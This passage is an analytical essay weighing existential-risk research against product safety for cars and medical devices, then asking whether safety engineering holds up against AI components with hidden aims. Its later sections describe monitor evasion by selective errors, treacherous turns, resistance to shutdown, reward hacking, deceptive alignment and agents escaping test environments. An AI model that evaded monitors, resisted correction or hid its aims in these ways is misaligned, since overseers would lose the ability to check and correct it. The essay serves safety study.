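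Other statements address slightly different issues. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton called the replacement of humans by smarter machines "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination", but added that people urgently need to confront bias and discrimination. Krueger, who works on existential risk, writes in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* that his field adopted the name "AI safety" around 2015 to gain legitimacy, by including things like "making self-driving cars not crash". He says this diluted the phrase, but he doesn't say whether the work on cars is less important.

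Hinton's remark appears in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), an essay by the mathematician Olle Häggström, whose sympathies are mostly with existential-risk research. Häggström expected to find each side telling the other to be quiet, but found that existential-risk researchers rarely do this. Some of them explicitly decline to rank the two kinds of work. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) sets out research directions for people already worried about extinction and does not claim that the subject should override others. The case for calling product safety secondary therefore rests mostly on general arguments about priorities, applied here to cars and medical devices.

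### Counting future generations

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known argument. Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. The value of lives adds up, and a life counts the same whenever somebody lives it.
2. Extinction would prevent at least 10¹⁶ future lives.
3. People acting for humanity as a whole should do what has the highest expected value, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability.
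4. Some available work makes extinction slightly less likely.

**Conclusion:** that work should come before work that saves lives without affecting the risk of extinction, such as making cars safer.

The figure of 10¹⁶ future lives comes from assuming that a billion people at a time could live on Earth for another billion years, with lives of about a century. Lowering the probability of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would then be worth 100 million lives. If safer cars saved a million lives a year, saving that many would take them a century.

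Nobody can observe whether a research project has lowered the probability of extinction by 10⁻⁸. Even 271 million miles of driving were too few to establish Waymo's fatal crash rate, and there is no comparable record for extinction. Bostrom accepts that most of the risk lies in speculative scenarios, and that the usual estimates of 10–20% for this century depend heavily on subjective judgement. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* calls extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely.

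Bostrom replies that a risk can be hard to quantify without being negligible, because the analysis that makes it look small may be wrong. Suppose an analysis puts a disaster at one in a billion, but has a 1% chance of containing a serious flaw, in which case the true figure is one in 1,000. The overall probability is then about one in 100,000. This is a good answer to anyone who is certain that AI can't cause extinction. It supports premise 4 less well, because the same uncertainty applies to the project's effect, which could be harmful. Karnofsky himself warned that people trying to do good in this field could easily do harm.

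Bostrom's assumptions imply about 10 million new lives a year. If we discount future lives by 1% a year, the whole future is worth about a billion present lives, and the reduction of 10⁻⁸ is worth 10 of them instead of 100 million. But that discount also makes one death today as bad as about 21,000 deaths a thousand years from now, which is hard to defend.

A better reason to use a smaller number is that something else might end humanity first. If a risk of 10–20% per century continued indefinitely, humanity would last another 450 to 950 years on average. At 10 million lives a year, that is 4.5 to 9.5 billion future lives, about as many people as are alive now. The total would get anywhere near 10¹⁶ only if the risk fell almost to zero and stayed there. That might happen, but anyone making the argument has to give a reason to expect it.

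The conclusion also depends on ethical premises. In *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, Beckstead accepts that existential risk takes priority but calls this view highly sensitive to those premises. The priority follows if one adds up lives and treats a one-in-a-million chance of saving a million people as equal to saving one person for certain. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* disputes the priority even for people who care most about the far future, because other ways of improving that future may be worth as much. That argument doesn't directly support car safety, whose benefits mostly come sooner.

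A car maker owes the pedestrian in front of its car a working brake, whatever the value of future generations, and it would wrong that pedestrian if it cut brake tests to fund extinction research. Bostrom leaves room for such duties. He offers his principle as a rule of thumb for acting out of "impersonal concern for humankind as a whole", and accepts that there are other moral ends. The argument for putting existential risk first therefore has most force for a donor or a student choosing a field, and very little for an engineer already responsible for a product.

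### Who already pays for product safety?

Karnofsky also considered how neglected a problem is. He judged AI risk highly neglected because a large field worked on AI but only a few organisations tried to reduce its potential risks. He didn't compare it with product safety, but others can easily extend the argument:

1. An extra researcher usually achieves more on a problem that few people study.
2. Manufacturers already pay for product safety, because injuries lead to recalls, lawsuits and lost sales, and insurers and regulators add to the pressure.
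3. Nobody can sue a company after human extinction, so the ordinary incentives to prevent it are weaker.

**Conclusion:** an extra researcher would achieve more on existential risk.

Christiano (2020), in *Current work in AI alignment*, separates a system's competence from whether it is trying to do what people want. He expects competence to improve with time, while the problem of getting systems to try to do what people want probably persists. Missing a pedestrian is a failure of competence, so on this view the industry will fix it anyway, which could strengthen the argument that this work is secondary.

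Waymo and Uber were both spending money on safety, but that doesn't mean they were spending enough, or on the right things. Waymo had strong reasons to keep its cars out of closed freeway lanes, yet they entered closed lanes again after the June 2026 recall. Uber had removed two protections from its test cars before the fatal crash in Tempe.

Companies have the least incentive to improve safety where nobody can trace an injury to their product. If a diagnostic device becomes less accurate over time, its maker may never receive a complaint about the additional cases it misses. Far more researchers work on improving pedestrian detection for car companies than on counting the cases that hospital software missed. Researchers therefore have to judge neglectedness task by task, and independent measurement of products in service looks neglected even though the industry spends heavily on safety overall.

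*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that managers tend to favour short-term revenue over long-term safety. It covers developers of the most advanced AI models, so it supports premise 3 more directly than it supports any claim about car makers. It also cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning experts wanted more priority for safety research. When the examples included unfair or biased decisions, the share who wanted more priority stayed the same, but fewer people chose "much more". The experts seem to have wanted more of both kinds of research, with a stronger preference for research on rarer and graver accidents.

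Premise 1 also needs up-to-date facts, and Karnofsky was writing in 2016. By 2024, according to Häggström, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were all interested in how to give advanced AI the right goals, though none had a convincing plan.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

A third argument is about public and political attention:

1. Politicians, journalists and funders can deal with only a few AI risks at a time.
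2. Attention to one risk therefore takes attention from the others.
3. Extinction is the most important of these risks.

**Conclusion:** public discussion should concentrate on extinction, even if routine errors get less attention.

In practice, the other side accepts the first two premises more often but rejects the third. *Big bang, low bar* answers an editorial in *Nature* that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". In one version of this complaint, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which then distract from real harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) finds each step of that argument doubtful. The success of ChatGPT, for example, could explain both the investment and the worry.

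Premise 2 is an empirical claim, and Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested a version of it on 10,800 people in three online experiments, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Three groups read five headlines with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the headlines differed between groups in content but not in style. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

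The existential headlines worked, in that they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If they also distracted people, ratings of immediate risks should have fallen:

| Rating of immediate risks | Experiment | Scale | Change after existential headlines | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
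| Capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the seven estimates are increases, though only one is statistically significant. The one decrease narrowly missed significance at the usual 0.05 threshold and did not recur in the larger third experiment. Judging from its unadjusted P-value, that experiment is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A large distraction looks unlikely, at least for people who read a few headlines, but a small one is still possible, so the paper's title claims slightly more than its data support.

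The experiments don't show what happens after years of such coverage. The immediate risks they tested included bias, misinformation and job losses, and readers might react differently to crashes or missed tumours. Grant-makers also face a trade-off that people rating risks don't, because money spent on one risk can't be spent on another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals but doesn't show how institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention are affected.

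Häggström describes weak evidence about institutions from a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, which found that AI ethics gained attention and resources in the months after two widely reported open letters about existential risk. The letters may not have been the cause, because the release of GPT-4 and much else happened around the same time. The analysis does at least show that both subjects can grow together.

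People worried about extinction may benefit from talking about more immediate problems. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not mobilised the public for long, whereas concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. Gilardi concluded in a University of Zurich press release that public debate "shouldn’t be ‘either-or’".

### Two teams for a year

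Someone still has to decide where to spend money and researchers' time. Suppose a funder can pay ten researchers for one year. All the inputs below are assumptions, chosen to illustrate the comparison.

The first team studies errors in medical software that kill 1,000 people a year. It finds a way to prevent 1% of these deaths for 10 years. There is a 50% chance that the manufacturers would have done the same without the team's help, so its expected benefit is 1,000 × 0.01 × 10 × 0.5 = 50 lives saved.

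The second team studies existential risk. AI has a 1% chance of causing human extinction, and the team's work removes one millionth of that risk. If we count only the 8 billion people alive today, the work saves an expected 0.01 × 10⁻⁶ × 8 × 10⁹ = 80 lives.

| Change to the assumptions | Product safety | Existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 80 |
| Manufacturers would never have fixed the errors | 100 | 80 |
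| AI has a 10% chance of causing extinction | 50 | 800 |
| The second team removes a ten-millionth of the risk | 50 | 8 |
| 10¹⁶ future lives count too | 50 | 100 million |
| 10¹⁶ future lives count, but the second team is as likely to raise the risk as to lower it | 50 | 0 |

The existential-risk team can come out ahead even without counting future generations, so rejecting Bostrom's first premise isn't enough to settle the comparison. But it does so only if it removes more than about one part in 1.6 million of the risk, and the amount it removes is the least certain input in the calculation. A funder could investigate the medical deaths and ask manufacturers about their plans, but couldn't measure whether a year's research removed a millionth of the risk, a billionth or none.

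If future lives count in full, the size of the effect hardly matters, because the second team would do more expected good even if it reduced the risk by one part in a trillion. The comparison then depends on whether its work helps or harms on balance. A funder who can't tell has a poor reason to ignore 50 lives that can be saved fairly reliably.

### Rejecting the choice

Some researchers think that reducing present harms and reducing existential risk overlap too much to rank one above the other. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe. In the decisive one, which most of the literature assumes, an extremely capable system causes a sudden, large-scale event. In the accumulative one, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken institutions, markets and public trust, until an event that society could once have survived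 causes a collapse it can't recover from. If Kasirzadeh is right, reducing present harms can also reduce existential risk.

Kasirzadeh's hypothesis supports the case for ordinary product safety less than it might appear to. The harms she lists include manipulation, misinformation, surveillance, discrimination and cyberattacks, all of which could weaken a society's ability to respond to a crisis. A robotaxi stuck in a flood doesn't weaken that ability, and society recovers from even a thousand unrelated crashes, though each is a tragedy. Her hypothesis fits common-cause failures better. If the same learned controller ran much of a country's power grid, one error could disrupt hospitals, telephones and water at once. Kasirzadeh doesn't try to say how much disruption would be too much, so funders can't yet use her hypothesis to decide which present harms matter most.

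An earlier paper, *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022), makes a related argument that current AI could worsen other existential risks through its effects on politics and society. It presents this analysis as a first step and calls for estimates of how likely each route to greater risk is.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, object to treating AI safety as mainly about extinction. They think this excludes researchers who care about safety for other reasons, misleads the public about what the field does, and leads people who doubt the extinction scenarios to resist safety measures in general. They reviewed 383 papers, chosen from 2,783 that they found through database searches and citations. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, which is also a problem for pedestrian detectors. Only a few papers discussed existential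 risk directly.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review shows that a lot of safety research has nothing to do with extinction, but the proportions it found are less informative, because it mostly left out work that wasn't peer-reviewed, including the online forums where much of the discussion of existential risk takes place. It also left out papers specific to one application, which must have removed much of the engineering of cars and medical devices. A count of papers also doesn't address Bostrom's argument, which is about what is at stake. Someone who accepts the neglectedness argument could even cite the review in support, since it found so little work on extinction. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh don't dispute that existential risk deserves research. They want both kinds of work to count as AI safety, within the older tradition of making technology safe.

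Researchers have already proposed joining work on present-day and existential safety. Häggström credits Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), among many others, with stressing the continuities between "near-term" and "long-term" concerns. He would now drop those labels, because many experts think the dangerous systems could arrive within years. According to ARCHES, researchers on existential safety are likely to find useful collaborators in present-day safety and ethics, because many of the principles have counterparts there. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) also supports working on current systems, because a safety method that shows no sign of working on them is unlikely to work on future ones.

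Krueger's complaint about dilution is a fair warning to anyone who groups work on existential risk and work on accidents under one name. He recalls that when he became a research director at the UK government's AI safety institute, his fellow research director called himself an AI safety researcher but not an existential safety researcher. A government could fund an "AI safety" programme that studies only car crashes, or only extinction, and the public could not tell from the name which risk it left out. A joint programme can avoid this by stating how much it spends on each.

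## Do these methods work on a component that pursues its own aims?

Some existential-risk researchers object on technical grounds that safety engineering assumes a component's errors do not adapt to the safeguards. Fog, for example, doesn't get thicker because a car has a fog detector. But a highly capable AI system with the wrong goal might act so as to pass its checks, in which case a good test record would be falsely reassuring.

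The objection concerns agents, which are AI systems that choose and carry out a series of actions to reach a goal. Here, an agent has an aim if it selects actions by whether they lead to a certain outcome. It doesn't have to be conscious or hostile. Its aim may be wrong simply because training rewarded something slightly different from what the developers wanted.

Suppose a monitor catches 99% of harmful outputs when they occur at random. If a component produces 1,000 of them, about 10 get through. But if the component can predict which harmful outputs the monitor misses and produces only those, all 1,000 get through. A test with random errors would not reveal this weakness, because the monitor would still score 99%.

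### Failures independent of the monitor

The detectors in a car's perception system are only partly independent, but engineers can measure how often they fail together. Low sun may blind two detectors at once, but installing a second detector doesn't make low sun more frequent. If 5% of misses have a common cause, a designer can allow for that. If an agent acted only when both monitors would miss it, they would share every miss, and the second monitor would catch nothing that the first missed.

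Training can have a similar effect without any planning by the agent. If developers penalise a model whenever a monitor raises an alarm, they encourage good behaviour, but also any bad behaviour that the monitor misses. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI recommends hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from the automated graders that score the model in training, because monitors read that reasoning for signs of trouble.

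Car makers face a mild version of this problem. If they retrain a pedestrian detector until its monitor stops raising alarms, the remaining errors will mostly be ones the monitor can't detect. The problem becomes much worse when a system can work out what the monitor checks.

### A known list of unsafe states

A car's designers can list the most important unsafe states, such as being too close to an obstacle to stop. The list is incomplete, as Waymo's school-bus violations showed, but a car can only steer, brake and accelerate, which limits what it can do wrong. An agent that can write code, spend money and persuade people has far more options, and a more capable one will find options its designers overlooked.

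*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, describes a hypothetical AI whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being helpful and making money. Once it is capable enough, it implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain. The designers could have forbidden electrodes if they had thought of them, but the AI might then have found another method they had not forbidden.

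Designers can list the permitted actions and block everything else, so they don't have to list every hazard. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) takes a step in this direction, saying that developers should train the most capable models without live internet access. Like keeping a car off wet roads, this limits what the system can do. It also works only if the barrier holds. OpenAI has its own strongest models try to break out, and it adds monitoring because it doesn't think isolation is enough by itself.

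### A fallback able to regain control

Simplex-style runtime assurance works for a car because the network can't disconnect the brakes or change the car's stopping distance.

According to *Treacherous Turn*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, an agent beyond a certain level of capability could resist attempts to shut it down or change its goals. If so, developers would have to intervene before it reached that level, which nobody knows how to calculate. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, argue that people could lose control even of a system with the right goals if its abilities far exceeded human understanding, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports.

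Below that level, the fallback is simpler than a car's, because stopping on a motorway can kill somebody, whereas pausing a training run wastes only time and money. OpenAI adopted a rule in August 2026 that makes use of this difference. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If the alert suggests a violation of a critical security boundary, staff then have 30 minutes to show that it is false, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't.

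Stopping when in doubt is the right default. But the activity may continue for an hour, and whether that is too long depends on how much the model can do in that time. Developers will probably have to shorten the limit as models become faster and more capable.

### Test behaviour that predicts behaviour in use

Tests of a car's perception system are informative if the test images resemble what the car will encounter. Distribution shift often makes the tests less informative, but a pedestrian detector doesn't perform better just because someone is testing it.

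Bostrom argues that an AI might behave well only until it is strong enough to achieve its aims without cooperating. He calls this a treacherous turn. In his example, driverless trucks and military drones occasionally kill people through errors of judgement. Engineers make the systems smarter, accidents fall, and everyone concludes that smarter AI is safer. Researchers then test a much more general AI in isolation. It cooperates because that serves its aims while it is weak, so they release it, and it turns on them once it is strong enough. Bostrom concludes that greater intelligence makes AI safer up to a point and more dangerous after that.

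A calculation shows how hidden aims affect the value of testing. Suppose that, before any tests, a system has a 90% chance of being safe, a 5% chance of having an ordinary flaw that each test independently has a 50% chance of catching, and a 5% chance of having hidden aims and passing every test. A safe system always passes.

| Tests passed | Chance of an ordinary flaw | Chance of hidden aims |
|---|---|---|
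| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 2.6% | 5.1% |
| 5 | 0.16% | 5.3% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 5.3% |

Passing ten tests practically rules out the ordinary flaw but leaves the chance of hidden aims slightly higher than before, and more tests of the same kind wouldn't lower it. The result therefore depends mainly on the initial 5%, which is an assumption. People who disagree about Bostrom's argument mostly disagree about that number.

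Some evidence, such as an examination of the system's internal workings, could still lower the estimated chance that it has hidden aims, even though passing tests it can recognise would not. This answers the objection that the suspicion is impossible to dispel because good behaviour counts for nothing. Systems also seem unlikely to go from having no hidden aims to hiding them perfectly, so some would probably be caught while they were still bad at it.

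There is some evidence that tests can catch misbehaviour in present models. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a Wall Street Journal report that, compared with its predecessor, the model was less honest with users about what it had done and went beyond what they had authorised. This case can't show how many other models passed tests they should have failed.

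OpenAI's guidelines already recommend tracking how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and blocking further progress if the rate exceeds a set threshold. According to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*, David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before he left, has warned that a model may aim for a good score in tests and behave quite differently in use.

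A test can also mislead for ordinary reasons, such as distribution shift. In a November 2026 paper, Anthropic argued that single-prompt tests may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops (Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*). Longer and more realistic tests would reduce this shift.

### Failures that one survives and learns from

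Car safety relies heavily on the assumption that society can learn from a failure and correct it, even when the failure kills someone. After a fatal crash, investigators find out what happened, the company changes its software, and later cars are safer.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that engineers' methods would have to work the first time on an AI more capable than humanity. Such an AI could kill everyone, and engineers can practise only on systems too weak to do so. They compare this with launching a space probe, which nobody can reach to repair once it has left, although the probe's builders can try again with another one.

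Even a small risk adds up when people can't recover from a failure. If each of 20 new systems had a 1% chance of causing an unrecoverable disaster, the chance of getting through all 20 without one would be 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. A clean record would also be weak evidence that the next system is safe, because 20 releases without a disaster are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a risk of up to 14% per release.

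People usually reply that developers can learn from smaller failures first. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed, during limited internal use, in ways the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and found that models that did better on them also behaved more safely in use.

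This is good evidence that small failures can teach developers how to prevent similar ones. It doesn't answer Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, because a treacherous turn would look nothing like the failures before it. Bostrom suggests that an AI might even malfunction on purpose in a reassuring way, so that the engineers who investigate draw the wrong lesson. However, their argument depends on behaviour changing sharply at some level of capability. If dangerous behaviour grows gradually, early failures will be more informative.

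Safety engineers also have experience with accidents that are too severe to learn from by trial and error. To prevent meltdowns, for example, nuclear engineers study failed pumps and valves and work out which combinations of failures could lead to one. Robinson recommends applying the layers of redundancy and slow planning used in nuclear plants to AI, but warns that a major loss of control would do far more harm than a single meltdown. However, AI developers have no theory of their models comparable to the physics that lets nuclear engineers calculate much of what a reactor will do.

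OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) prioritizes risks that are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". The last criterion covers cases in which learning from failure comes too late. But a risk must also be measurable to qualify, and the risk from a component's hidden aims may be irremediable without being measurable.

### Are present and future accidents the same problem?

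Some researchers reject the sharp division between ordinary errors and wrong aims. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) treats accidents in present and future systems together. It defines an accident as a case where the designer had a certain objective in mind, but the system produced harmful and unexpected results. This definition covers both a car that fails to detect a pedestrian and Bostrom's AI with the electrodes.

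"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" uses a cleaning robot as its main example. A robot that learned to clean offices might be dangerous in a factory, a problem called distribution shift. It might also knock over a vase because that was the quickest way to the dirt. If it were rewarded for seeing no mess, it might switch off its camera, which researchers call reward hacking. A component can defeat a check in this way without having any long-term plan.

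Reward hacking makes the paper's approach convincing, because it shows that errors can adapt to a check long before a system is capable enough to threaten anyone. Developers can therefore study adaptive behaviour now, on systems they can switch off. But problems that fit the same definition don't necessarily have the same remedy. For example, training the robot on pictures of factories would help with the first problem but not with the camera problem.

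Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, compared three categories from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with real cases and found them too narrow. One case was Watson, an IBM system meant to recommend cancer treatments, on which a Texas hospital spent $62 million over five years. Privacy law kept the developers from using patient records, so they trained it on guidelines and journal articles. Its advice was often too general to be useful. Doctors revised lung cancer treatment after a new drug was approved based on 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer, but Watson's recommendations did not change. The programme ended before any doctor trusted Watson enough to use it on patients.

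They also discuss the Uber crash in Tempe and a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016. They argue that test cars are expected to fail, so investigators should ask whether the safety measures around them were adequate. They overstate the Tempe findings by calling Uber's poor safety culture the official cause, when the safety board listed the company's failings only as contributing factors. Their argument still holds. Whatever its agents' aims, an AI developer that keeps complete logs of them but never reads the logs makes the same mistake Uber's managers made with their recordings of operators.

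### What system safety adds

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies seven lessons from Nancy Leveson to AI. The first is that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. An unreliable component is acceptable if its errors can't lead to a hazard, and a reliable one can still be involved in an accident. The vision system of the Tesla in Florida was not designed to recognise a lorry crossing its path. Dobbe's remedy is either to make such lorries detectable or to use the system only where its errors can't be dangerous.

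This is a better reply to the technical objection than any improvement in component reliability. Leveson's definition of a hazard assumes the worst conditions around the system, so the analysis doesn't need errors to be random. It asks which states the system must never enter and who can prevent them. Dobbe gives four conditions for keeping a process under control. For developers who supervise an agent, they become four questions:

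- **Goal:** which limits must the agent never break?
- **Action:** can staff stop it or change what it does?
- **Observability:** can they tell what it is doing?
- **Model:** do they understand it well enough to predict what it will do next?

To control a process, people need a goal, a way to act on the process, a way to observe it and an accurate model of how it works. A developer can make progress on the first three with clear rules, a working pause button and good logs, but the fourth is harder. Leveson says that accidents often happen because the controller's model doesn't match the process, and people supervising a component more capable than themselves would probably have a poor model of it. Engineers can use system safety methods to identify this problem, but the methods don't solve it.

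Dobbe also criticises AI safety research for concentrating on the inside of the model. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) extends this criticism to an international scientific review. The criticism is fair for accidents like the one in Tempe, but less fair for an agent with hidden aims, because that hazard comes from inside the model and better management alone would not reveal it.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

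Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier models, have begun to borrow these tools. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* proposed that developers write safety cases for both self-regulation and government regulation. Buhl, Hilton and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute recommend safety cases for checking whether a system meets the thresholds in a company's safety framework. In its sketches of such cases, Anthropic writes that a mathematical guarantee is probably infeasible and that the ideal result would be a limit on the probability of catastrophe.

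*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) shows how close the argument can come to conventional safety engineering. Alignment means getting a system to act as people intend, and in debate, AI systems learn by arguing against each other before a judge. The developer has to defend four claims:

1. Training has come close to the point where neither side can do better by changing its strategy.
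2. At that point, the system makes mistakes in no more than a small share of cases.
3. The error rate stays below a limit, ε, while the system keeps learning in use.
4. The system can't cause an unacceptable outcome at an error rate of ε.

As with a car, the argument has to show that the whole system can tolerate the component's mistakes. But the fourth claim is much harder to defend if the errors aren't random. Suppose a system answers a million questions with an error rate of one in 10,000, and three wrong answers in a row would cause a disaster. If the errors are independent, the chance of this is about one in a million. But a system that could choose which answers to get wrong could cause the disaster with just three of the roughly 100 errors that this rate allows. The claim therefore has to hold for the worst arrangement of errors, and that is realistic only where a few errors can't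 do serious harm, however they are arranged.

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, the safety assurance specialists Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise how the AI field has applied their method, the safety case, to alignment. They also work through a safety case on deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only because that serves its own aims.

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents left their test environments and reached other organisations' systems. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before developers continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a full safety case, which OpenAI calls "an aspirational north star". OpenAI says it will be hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power, because models become complex in new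 ways at each level of capability. Its guidelines cover containment, monitoring and training to reduce misaligned behaviour. They also recommend tamper-proof records and an alert that automatically pauses a run. They don't cover the use of a finished model, inside or outside the company.

Writing the safety case before training rather than before release is an improvement, because an agent could do harm while it is still learning. Mowshowitz isn't sure the guidelines would be enough, but thinks following them fully would be far better than current practice. By 18 November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moves to the next stage.

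The weak point is the independence of the reviewers. OpenAI's decisions may go to its own advisory group, with oversight by a committee of its foundation's board. Leveson's warning about confirmation bias applies strongly here, because a company that has spent heavily on a model has a strong incentive to find the case for its safety convincing.

Altman and Brockman have since proposed common standards that would require companies to prove their safeguards are adequate before their models cross each capability threshold. This resembles a safety integrity level, with stricter evidence for greater danger, but there is no agreed unit for measuring capability. OpenAI favours perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, combined with other tests. According to InfoCom, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and don't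 capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures, which come from its internal code.
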